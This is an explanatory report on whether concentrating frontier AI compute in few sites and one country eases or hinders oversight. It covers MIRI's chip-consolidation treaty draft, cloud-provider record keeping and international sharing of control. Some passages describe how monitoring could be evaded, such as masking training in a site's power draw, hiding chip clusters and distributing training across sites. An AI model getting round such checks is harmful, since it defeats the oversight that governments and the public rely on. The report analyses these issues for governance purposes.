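# Does geographic concentration of frontier compute make AI oversight easier or harder?

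## What concentration means and how concentrated frontier compute is

Frontier compute is the AI chips and data centres that companies use to develop and run the most capable AI models. Most of it is in the United States, much of it on very large campuses. Researchers and governments disagree about whether this helps or hinders oversight. Supervision might be fairly simple with few sites to watch and one legal system to work through. But this also puts most of the world's AI hardware under one government's authority, and the failure of a large site could do a lot of damage. "Concentration" refers to several different things here, some of which make oversight easier and others harder.

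Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and run specialised AI chips. Its rule of thumb for "neighbouring" is less than 10 km apart. The chips are either graphics processors (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Companies use them to run experiments, train new models and serve customers. From the air, a data centre resembles a group of warehouses, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists features that distinguish it: banks of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The biggest campuses have a power capacity above 1,000 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Operators can divide such a campus among several users and run many jobs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers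 ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A company can also train one model on chips in several separate data centres, which is called distributed training.

Analysts compare sites in two units. Megawatts of IT power measure how much electricity the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip, measure how much computing the hardware can do. Analysts calculate them by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure (1.979 × 10¹⁵), then multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of a million Google TPUv7 chips, which count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures capacity and doesn't account for how well a chip suits a particular job.

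Oversight here means three tasks. Monitoring is finding out which companies are training which models, and on how many chips. Incident response is acting when something has gone wrong, for instance when an intruder has copied a model or someone has to shut off a running system. Enforcement is making companies follow rules they would rather not follow. A government can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. For example, satellite photographs help with monitoring but don't give a government the ability to switch off chips.

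Chips attract regulators because the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and trained models) can easily be copied by anyone who has them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four ways in which hardware differs. Large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to hand them over. Computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. And a small number of companies dominate key steps in making the chips. Only detection depends much on where the chips end up, because a thousand chips spread across forty basements would be far harder to find than a thousand in one hall.

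Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could use these properties to do three things through hardware: gain visibility into AI development, allocate computing power towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. Visibility and enforcement correspond to two of the oversight tasks. Allocation goes beyond oversight, because a government that decides who gets chips is steering the industry as well as supervising it. The researchers list centralisation of power among the risks of the approach. They also concede that some specialised models may be dangerous without needing much hardware, and a policy aimed at large data centres would miss those.

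One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In May 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) argued that the shortage of AI chips had increased American leverage over where they go. That leverage applies only until the chips are delivered. Once they are installed, leverage depends on who has authority over the building, the power supply and the owner.

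### Four kinds of concentration

Concentration by country is the share of compute on the territory of one state, the host state. Location largely determines whose police and courts can reach the buildings. Territory is the simplest jurisdictional hook, or legal basis for a government to claim authority. A company's nationality is another, so the US government may have some claim to authority over an American firm's data centre abroad. If one country hosts nearly all frontier compute, fewer governments have to agree before anyone can act, but the rest of the world depends on that country acting well. The worry is political capture, in which those who should oversee an activity come to serve its owners or the government in power.

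Concentration by regional power grid is easier to overlook. Two campuses with different owners can lose power at the same time if they are on the same grid, so counting sites can overstate how independent they are.

Concentration by site is the amount of compute on one campus. It determines how many places inspectors have to visit and guards have to protect. At the extreme, it creates a single point of failure, meaning a site, firm or authority whose loss disables the whole system.

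Concentration by owner is the share of frontier compute that a few companies hold. With five owners, a regulator has to deal with five well-funded legal departments.

Concentration by site, by owner and by country can vary separately. A company could spread its chips over fifty small halls in one country, which would be concentrated by owner and by country but hardly at all by site. An international body could run a single giant campus on neutral ground, which would concentrate compute at one site without putting it under one country's control. Moving American chips from thirty buildings into three doesn't change which government is in charge of them. So even if fewer sites are easier to guard, it doesn't follow that it is good for the United States to host most of the compute.

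### Shares by country

The most familiar figure is for May 2025, when, by Epoch AI's count, the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which used to matter in supercomputing, had marginal shares. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two estimates give roughly the same proportions. The lower shares in the second don't show a decline, because it counts chips accumulated over several years, while the first measures the performance of known clusters on one date.

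*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute in 2025. By its estimate, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana.

China's share is the least certain of these numbers. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's Chinese cluster data as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, and its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all compute in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the May 2025 shares, notes that customers can rent many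 of the systems in its dataset remotely. Its data are therefore a guide to where hardware is located, but only a loose guide to whose models run on it.

Other counts give the United States a much lower share because they measure things other than frontier compute. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, tracks the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres. Its *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases* puts the American share of hyperscale capacity at 54% at the end of 2024, and its *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* puts it at 55% in the third quarter of 2025. But that capacity also runs search engines, online shops, social networks and games. A cruder measure counts every operational data centre equally, whether it holds a few racks or a million chips. By that measure, the United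 States has 5,427 data centres, or 45% of the world total, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*.

Comparing sites by megawatts also ignores differences between chips. Colossus 2, a campus in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1,180 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about 480 per megawatt. If these two sites are at all typical, a comparison in megawatts overstates China's compute relative to that of the US by a factor of more than two.

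### Shares by region, site and owner

Within countries, hyperscale capacity clusters in a few places. Twenty states or metropolitan areas hold 60% of the world's total, and 15 of them are American, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026). Oladimeji's *20 Markets Hold 60% Of Hyperscale Data Center Capacity* (2026) puts Northern Virginia alone at 11% and Beijing at 6%. AI sites are distributed somewhat differently. Of the 99 that Epoch AI covers, 15 are in Texas, 7 each in Ohio and Virginia, and 4 each in Nebraska and Iowa. These figures don't measure dependence on a particular grid, because grids do not follow state lines and some campuses generate part of their own electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes how that site's owner installed gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi to power it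 quickly.

The five largest AI campuses by power are all American. In late 2026 Epoch AI estimated their size as follows.

| Campus | Chip owner | Known users | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
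| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Abilene moves up to second place by computing capacity because it gets more out of each megawatt than New Carlisle does. The order changes quickly, and as recently as early November 2026 Epoch AI had New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so small gaps in the table mean little.

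These five campuses hold a modest part of the world's AI compute. Together they have about 4.4 gigawatts, or 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 tracked sites. Epoch AI estimates that its data cover 46% of global AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If compute is roughly proportional to power, the five campuses would hold about 13% of the world total, with a range of 8% to 22%, and Colossus 2 alone would hold a little under 4%. There is little sign that the largest site's share is growing. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is a factor of 3.3 a year, the same as Stanford HAI's figure for the growth of world capacity since 2022.

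Epoch AI looks mainly for sites that will reach about 100 MW and that opened in 2024 or later, and it has searched the United States more thoroughly than anywhere else. Small sites are harder to find and could add up to a lot of compute, so a list that starts with the largest sites will make compute look more concentrated than it is. The customs-based estimate is a better guide to the American share than the number of American sites on the list.

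Ownership is much more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The five don't include SpaceX, whose AI division owns the largest campus. AI developers often don't own the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 and shares them with Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor, so a regulator who wanted to know what was running there would have at least three companies to ask.

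Another limitation of the country and owner figures is that they cover all AI compute, not just frontier compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. The rest went to other developers, social media recommendation systems, and many other uses. The American share of frontier compute could well be higher than the American share of all AI compute, because all five developers are American.

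### One site or ten

Whether it is safer to have few sites or many depends on what one is afraid of. Suppose a company can put the same number of chips on one site or on ten equal ones. Every site, whatever its size, has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year, and the failures are independent of one another. (The 2% is invented. Any small number would make the point.)

The chance that all ten sites run all year without failing is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 18%. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷, and the chance that five or more fail is below one in a million. With a single site, the chance of any failure and the chance of total failure are both 2%.

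| | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| At least one site fails | 2% | 18% |
| Every site fails | 2% | practically zero |
| Average share of capacity lost per year | 2% | 2% |

Theft of a trained model belongs in the top row. A model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. If all ten sites hold the weights, a thief needs to break into only one, so the company with ten sites runs about nine times the risk of the company with one. This is a weakest-link risk, meaning that it occurs if any one site fails and so grows with the number of sites. The risk depends on how many sites hold a copy, so if the company kept the weights at only two of its ten sites, it would be 4%. Theft of the chips themselves differs less between the two companies, because a burglar at one of ten sites gets away with at most a tenth of them.

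The second row covers total outage. If hospitals or an army relied on the models, they would lose all access once in fifty years on average with a single site, and almost never with ten. The bottom row shows that spreading compute across sites does not reduce the average loss. It replaces a rare complete loss with more frequent small ones, which is worth doing if losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth.

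The least realistic assumption is that a huge campus and a small one are equally likely to fail. The owner of one large site can spend on it what would otherwise be split among ten. If this halved the site's yearly risk from 2% to 1%, consolidation (moving chips or dangerous material from many places to fewer) would look even better against theft, with a risk of 1% compared with 18% for ten small sites. It would still be far worse than ten sites against total outage. But a large site is also a more attractive target. If it drew enough attackers to raise its yearly risk tenfold, from 2% to 20%, it would be slightly worse than ten small sites even for theft. The break-even point is the 18% in the table, so a single site can be about nine times as likely to fail as each small one before it loses its advantage against theft.

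The other weak assumption is that sites fail independently. One event can stop all ten sites if they share a grid, an owner or a piece of software. If such an event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the risk of all ten going down rises from practically zero to 0.5%. That is still a quarter of the single site's 2%, but building more sites on the same grid and under the same owner would not reduce it.

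## The case that concentration makes oversight easier

People who want AI chips in fewer places mainly argue that overseers could get access more easily. To find out what the chips are doing, or to stop them, an overseer has to reach either the chips or someone who controls them, and that takes less work with a few large sites than with thousands of small ones. Some proposals would move chips into monitored sites. Others would have the few large cloud providers keep records and enforce rules.

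### What concentration adds to the properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues have names for the four properties of hardware described earlier: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. They rate compute high on all four, and they don't rate any other input high on any of them.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
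| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large sites help oversight most by being easier to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 MW before counting networking, storage and cooling, and by one estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite, only about 140 data centres in the world were above 100 MW in 2023. An inspectorate could work through a list of that length, but smaller sites are far more numerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100s.

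Once inspectors have located a data centre, a power meter might help them learn what is running inside it. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips repeatedly compute and exchange results, which gives the site's power draw a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that looks for this rhythm. The meter detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways of hiding training that were tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per round succeeded. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model this way. These are simulations, and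 they assume that the inspectors know about the site and have a meter on it. If compute is concentrated in fewer sites, inspectors have fewer meters to install and protect from tampering.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply. At a large site, one person can do this to many chips at once. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the measure that still works when all other monitoring leaves doubt, because the operator can cut the power from a single point. This helps only if the operator has to obey the overseer.

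Concentration makes compute only slightly easier to quantify. An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications at any site, so having them in one hall mostly saves travel.

The bottlenecks in the chip supply chain are in manufacturing, and they would exist wherever the chips ended up. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) points out that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. But if those few suppliers shipped only to a few declared sites, inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its rack and would notice if one failed to arrive. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if authorities can track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the rules take effect.

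### The consolidation article in MIRI's draft treaty

The most developed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff think that AI far more capable than people could well cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop anyone from building such a system until it could be built safely. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

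The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Governments would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from inspectors, who could also monitor them. The upper limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. These limits would accomplish little if people could train on unmonitored chips, so Article V, "Chip Consolidation", addresses that problem.

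The article applies to every "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same job. The definition includes a memory limit because a developer would need memory most to train one model across many small sites.

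Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could write chips off and then repair them. Governments could not spread their chips over so many places that monitoring became impractical, and the treaty's technical body could order them to consolidate further. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

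Owners would keep their chips. A site with more than 10,000 H100e could stay in place and remain privately owned once inspectors had secured it and installed monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move them into larger monitored facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation.

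Article VII covers what happens inside the monitored sites. Inspectors would be present continuously at first, with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what they were running, and inspectors could rerun some of it to confirm this. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than inference (running a finished model). If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Such close supervision has domestic precedents. American meat producers, for example, may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site.

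Consolidating chips is an unusual proposal, even among people who favour strict controls. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only the MIRI draft includes moving chips into monitored facilities.

### The arithmetic of the 16-chip limit

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because of how long a prohibited training run would take on them. If a developer gets half of the H100's peak 8-bit speed in practice, which the researchers call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips manage

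16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

At that rate, 10²² operations take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ take a hundred times as long, almost exactly two years. So someone with an unmonitored cluster could soon finish a run that should have had approval, but would need much longer to finish one that the treaty bans. The same calculation gives the times for larger clusters. The last column shows when authorities would be monitoring clusters of each size, according to a staged timetable in the draft's appendix.

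| Cluster (H100e) | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 H100e or smaller, the authorities would reach each size at about the time its owner could finish a banned run, or a little before. (The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the 120 days in Article V but seems more realistic.) Starting with the largest clusters would also bring most chips under monitoring quickly, if the researchers are right that the vast majority are in relatively few facilities. They base this on a curve fitted to known AI supercomputers, which is weak evidence about unlisted clusters.

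The top row counts against the argument that large sites are safer. A cluster of 100,000 H100e could break the ban in an afternoon. Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million, could in theory do it in 11 minutes, though nobody could organise a real training run that short. A million chips in one place are easier to find than ten thousand scattered ones, but they leave almost no time to react if their owner or the host state expels the inspectors. The draft therefore relies on having people already on site and being able to cut the power. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips instead, which might leave a rule-breaker needing a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the longer warning wasn't clearly worth losing the chips' benefits.

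The limit may also be too loose. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), also from MIRI, found that it needs tightening because a developer could train a banned model across several sites that each stay within it.

### Why consolidation might be temporary

Scher and colleagues favour concentration because they want inspectors to know what each chip is doing, and they think this requires physical access to today's chips. Chips could in principle report their own location and use, or stop working unless an authority renewed their licence. But current chips have weak security, and an owner who controls the building could probably defeat such features or decline to install the software. The researchers think that, for now, the only alternative to consolidating the existing chips is to destroy them.

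Scher and colleagues take their timetable for better chips from a 2024 CNAS study by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which estimated that features able to withstand secret cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop. Scher's team saw no significant progress over the following year, so they kept that estimate and added time for manufacturers to build the features into new chips or for technicians to add them to old ones. They think adding them to old chips could take only one or two years if authorities already knew where the chips were. Consolidating chips in known locations would therefore make it easier to add the features that could later replace consolidation.

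If such chips arrive, a government could monitor ten sites about as well as one, and spreading compute out would also protect it against a total outage. The case for physical concentration is therefore strongest for the next several years.

### Cloud companies as record keepers and enforcers

A second argument depends on who owns the chips and hardly at all on where they are. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments oversee AI through the companies that rent out computing power, much as they already use banks to combat money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. These companies would protect models from theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify what customers say about themselves and their work, and cut off customers who break the rules.

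The companies already have much of the information. They track each customer's chip use for billing, and they collect basic technical data on how the hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from inference and to estimate its size, without looking at the customer's code or data. It isn't enough to show what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a simple scheme that Egan and Heim proposed, in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, or about 28 million H100-hours on the assumptions used above, a provider could start asking questions at half that, 14 million.

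Oversight looks practical because five companies hold most of the world's AI compute. This argument depends on the small number of companies, so it would work just as well if each spread its chips over hundreds of buildings.

Oversight through cloud providers works less well when the provider and the customer are the same company. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train their own models on their own chips, so they would keep records on themselves. Heim and colleagues rightly say the rules should cover internal use too, but their scheme was supposed to improve on companies' reports about themselves. A cloud company may also hesitate to cut off a customer that brings in much of its revenue.

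The scheme has also lost its main legal support. Heim and colleagues based their case study on Executive Order 14110, under which the US government was beginning to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. The order was in effect only from October 2023 to January 2025.

### What the argument assumes

All these proposals work only if the most dangerous AI comes from the largest training runs. Belfield says his would be "much less motivating" if bigger runs stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for huge sites. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than a single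 chip after three. They therefore propose that the treaty also ban research that makes training more efficient, which supporters of consolidation may be less willing to accept. Without that ban, consolidation would make oversight easier for a few years at most.

The focus on training is a related weakness. If a finished model is dangerous, authorities have to control its use, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder to monitor than training. They wrote that as of August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is now harder to defend, since AI does a growing share of the research at the leading labs.

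The case also assumes that hidden compute will stay small. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is the assumption most likely to fail first as dangerous training requires less hardware. By their count, researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and after further tracing something like a million might remain unaccounted for. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each. If those were H100s, a single cluster would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, but would need nearly eight months to reach 10²⁶. A modest hidden stock is therefore a serious problem for a treaty meant to halt AI progress, but a smaller one for rules that cover only the largest runs. Distributed training makes the problem worse because it lets developers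 combine hidden clusters. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that such training is harder to detect and to shut down.

Finally, somebody has to be willing to act on what the monitoring shows. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this out, along with the question of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The MIRI draft does address it, but requires the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council for a special inspection of a suspected secret site. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. Each would still have its own intelligence services and its inspectors at the other's declared sites. Each could therefore check the other much better than it can now, but least well at the undeclared sites that matter most.

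### Consolidation in more than one country

None of this requires the chips to be in the United States, or in any single country. Under the MIRI draft, each government consolidates the chips on its own territory, and large sites stay where they are. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could divide control by installing switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or by placing important sites in third countries, which could seize them if either left the treaty. Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to certify national regulators. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips.

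Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse centralised AI infrastructure and the monitoring that goes with it, but argue that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they say, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a reason to prefer their treaty to a race, but not to prefer American hosting to any other kind. It would also do little to reassure countries outside the Executive Council, which would have to declare their chips to a body in which the United States and China each held a veto.

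## The case against leaving compute under one government

Countries that host little compute already depend on others' decisions. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, European organisations gained and then lost access to an AI model with frontier cybersecurity abilities. Some critics of concentration think that putting so much compute under one authority endangers oversight, because nobody is left who can correct the overseer. Others would accept a few large sites, provided that several governments held power over them.

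### One Western project or several

The fullest statement of the first view is Davidson and Hadshar's research note for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which is about AI projects rather than data centres. They consider whether the West should have one project or several to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any economically useful task a person can do. They call development centralised when a single project does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. The US government could centralise development by merging the existing companies or by shutting down all but the leader.

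If the West had a single AI project, its companies would no longer cut corners on safety to beat each other. Davidson and Hadshar think this gain might be modest. Regulation could also restrain the companies, and competition leads them to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling Western compute might lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might centralise in response, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to stop.

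It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target, and China might start trying to steal the weights before the defences were ready. The risk of leaks also grows with the number of employees. In an example from the discussion below the post, a national project with 1,000 employees, any of whom could leak, replaces three companies with 100 each.

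Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that power would concentrate. No rival company would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have only weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government, because the president's attention would go to one project instead of several. And it would be easier to hide a secret loyalty, a bias that someone trains into a model so that it favours its makers. At worst, a small group could use the project to stage a coup and keep power permanently.

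Rules could soften this. For example, the government could limit the project to pre-training and safety testing, and let several private companies adapt and sell the results. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last, because a monopoly doesn't have to sell its products to survive, as a company in a competitive market does, and would sell them only as long as the policy required it.

Their best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely, and think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. Davidson later grew more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

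### What readers objected to

Several readers thought the note underrated the security advantage. One of them supposed that a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three projects, even if dividing the hacker's effort cuts the chance of each theft to 33%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. This is the weakest-link risk described earlier, applied to companies instead of sites. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance of each theft would have to fall to about 21%.

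The reply was that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single project. Davidson and Hadshar expect the US government could protect two to five projects at the second-highest of five security grades, and perhaps at the highest. If so, the reader's percentages are far too high, although nobody in the discussion had evidence for either side's estimates.

Another reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. If each draw carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 14% for three independent draws and 26% for six. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. Davidson answered that a single good project might save everyone else, by publishing a method for making AI safe or by producing evidence of danger that no developer could ignore. Suppose, for illustration, that each project independently has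 a 40% chance of learning how to make AGI safe.

| | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one project succeeds | 40% | 92% |
| Every project succeeds | 40% | 1% |

Five projects are far better than one if a single success is enough, but far worse if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Davidson thinks the first case matters more at present and for the next few years, but that the second could matter more once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. His critic thinks attack is generally easier than defence, and doubts that companies would hand over valuable secrets to competitors. Analysing data centres won't settle their disagreement about how dangerous a badly made AGI would be in a world that also contained good ones.

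One reader observed that a single project is much easier to stop than many because fewer people have to agree, and this was conceded in the reply. But the reader added that a government closely supervising several projects could pause them all. The urn critic argued that supervision this strict amounts to centralisation. Davidson distinguished the two, arguing that a government that decides who may train models has less power than one that also owns the only model.

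### What carries over to the location of compute

Moving a data centre doesn't change the number of projects. Five companies would race each other as hard with all their chips in Texas as with chips in five countries. Davidson and Hadshar discuss location only in a footnote, where they treat "Western" as meaning American, partly because most of Google DeepMind's data centres are in the United States. They say that if projects were spread across several countries, racing would be harder to regulate, so merging them would do more good. Merging them would also do more harm, because it would remove more independent centres of power.

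| Claim about a single project | Does it hold for compute in a single country? |
|---|---|
| Companies stop racing each other | No, though one government can regulate them all |
| Thieves have fewer targets | Only if fewer sites hold the weights |
| Developers take fewer risky draws | No |
| Rivals can no longer expose wrongdoing | No, the rivals are still there |
| The project and the government grow too close | Partly |
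| The rest of the world loses access to the best AI | Yes, if the government decides to cut it off |
| Development is easier to stop | Yes, for the host government |

Rival American companies can still expose each other's failings, but they all depend on the same authorities for permits, grid connections and export licences. Competition between them protects foreign customers only while the US government lets them sell. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, the government used export controls in June 2026 to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, for domestic reasons, and allies lost access as a side effect.

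A government that can stop AI development at every company on its soil can use that power for oversight, but it can also shield a company it favours or take over a project for itself. Davidson and Hadshar's analysis is therefore a good argument for keeping several companies, but a weaker one for spreading data centres across countries. Spreading them helps only if the new host countries would restrain the United States when it mattered.

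### Few sites and several governments

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI began to improve itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become so much stronger than everyone else that it would in effect govern the world. If several governments shared control of the project, the others could oppose any one that turned authoritarian. The note favours a coalition of democracies over a global body, mainly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to a global body. The argument is strongest if AI's abilities leap suddenly. With slower progress, competitors would have time to catch up, and ordinary diplomacy might be enough.

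An American plan of 1946 would have spread atomic plants among nations for similar reasons. Three current proposals would share control of compute to different degrees. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project with shared data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a compute coalition, a loose, informal network of democracies that host data centres. A third proposal, posted on an online forum, would place most frontier compute under an international body and let its member states switch that compute off.

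| | Who could inspect | Who could stop a run | If the host state seizes a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The joint organisation, for members' own large runs | A majority of votes, or founders with kill switches | Founders use the kill switches and withhold the key to the weights |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Each host, under its own law | Each host, for compute on its soil | No joint remedy, but other hosts keep their own compute |
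| Multi-sovereign body | The body, with national authorities overseeing it | The body, or a minority of its members | Members switch off the chips or, as a last resort, attack the site |

Forethought proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built an early global network of communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The organisation would hire one or more companies to do the work. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founders' territory. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty under which members could train their own models with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the organisation approved and they accepted oversight to verify that the models couldn't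 do much to automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times higher than the one for the ban in MIRI's draft, and Colossus 2 could reach it in about eight days on the assumptions used earlier. The treaty doesn't create an inspectorate to watch the joint project itself.

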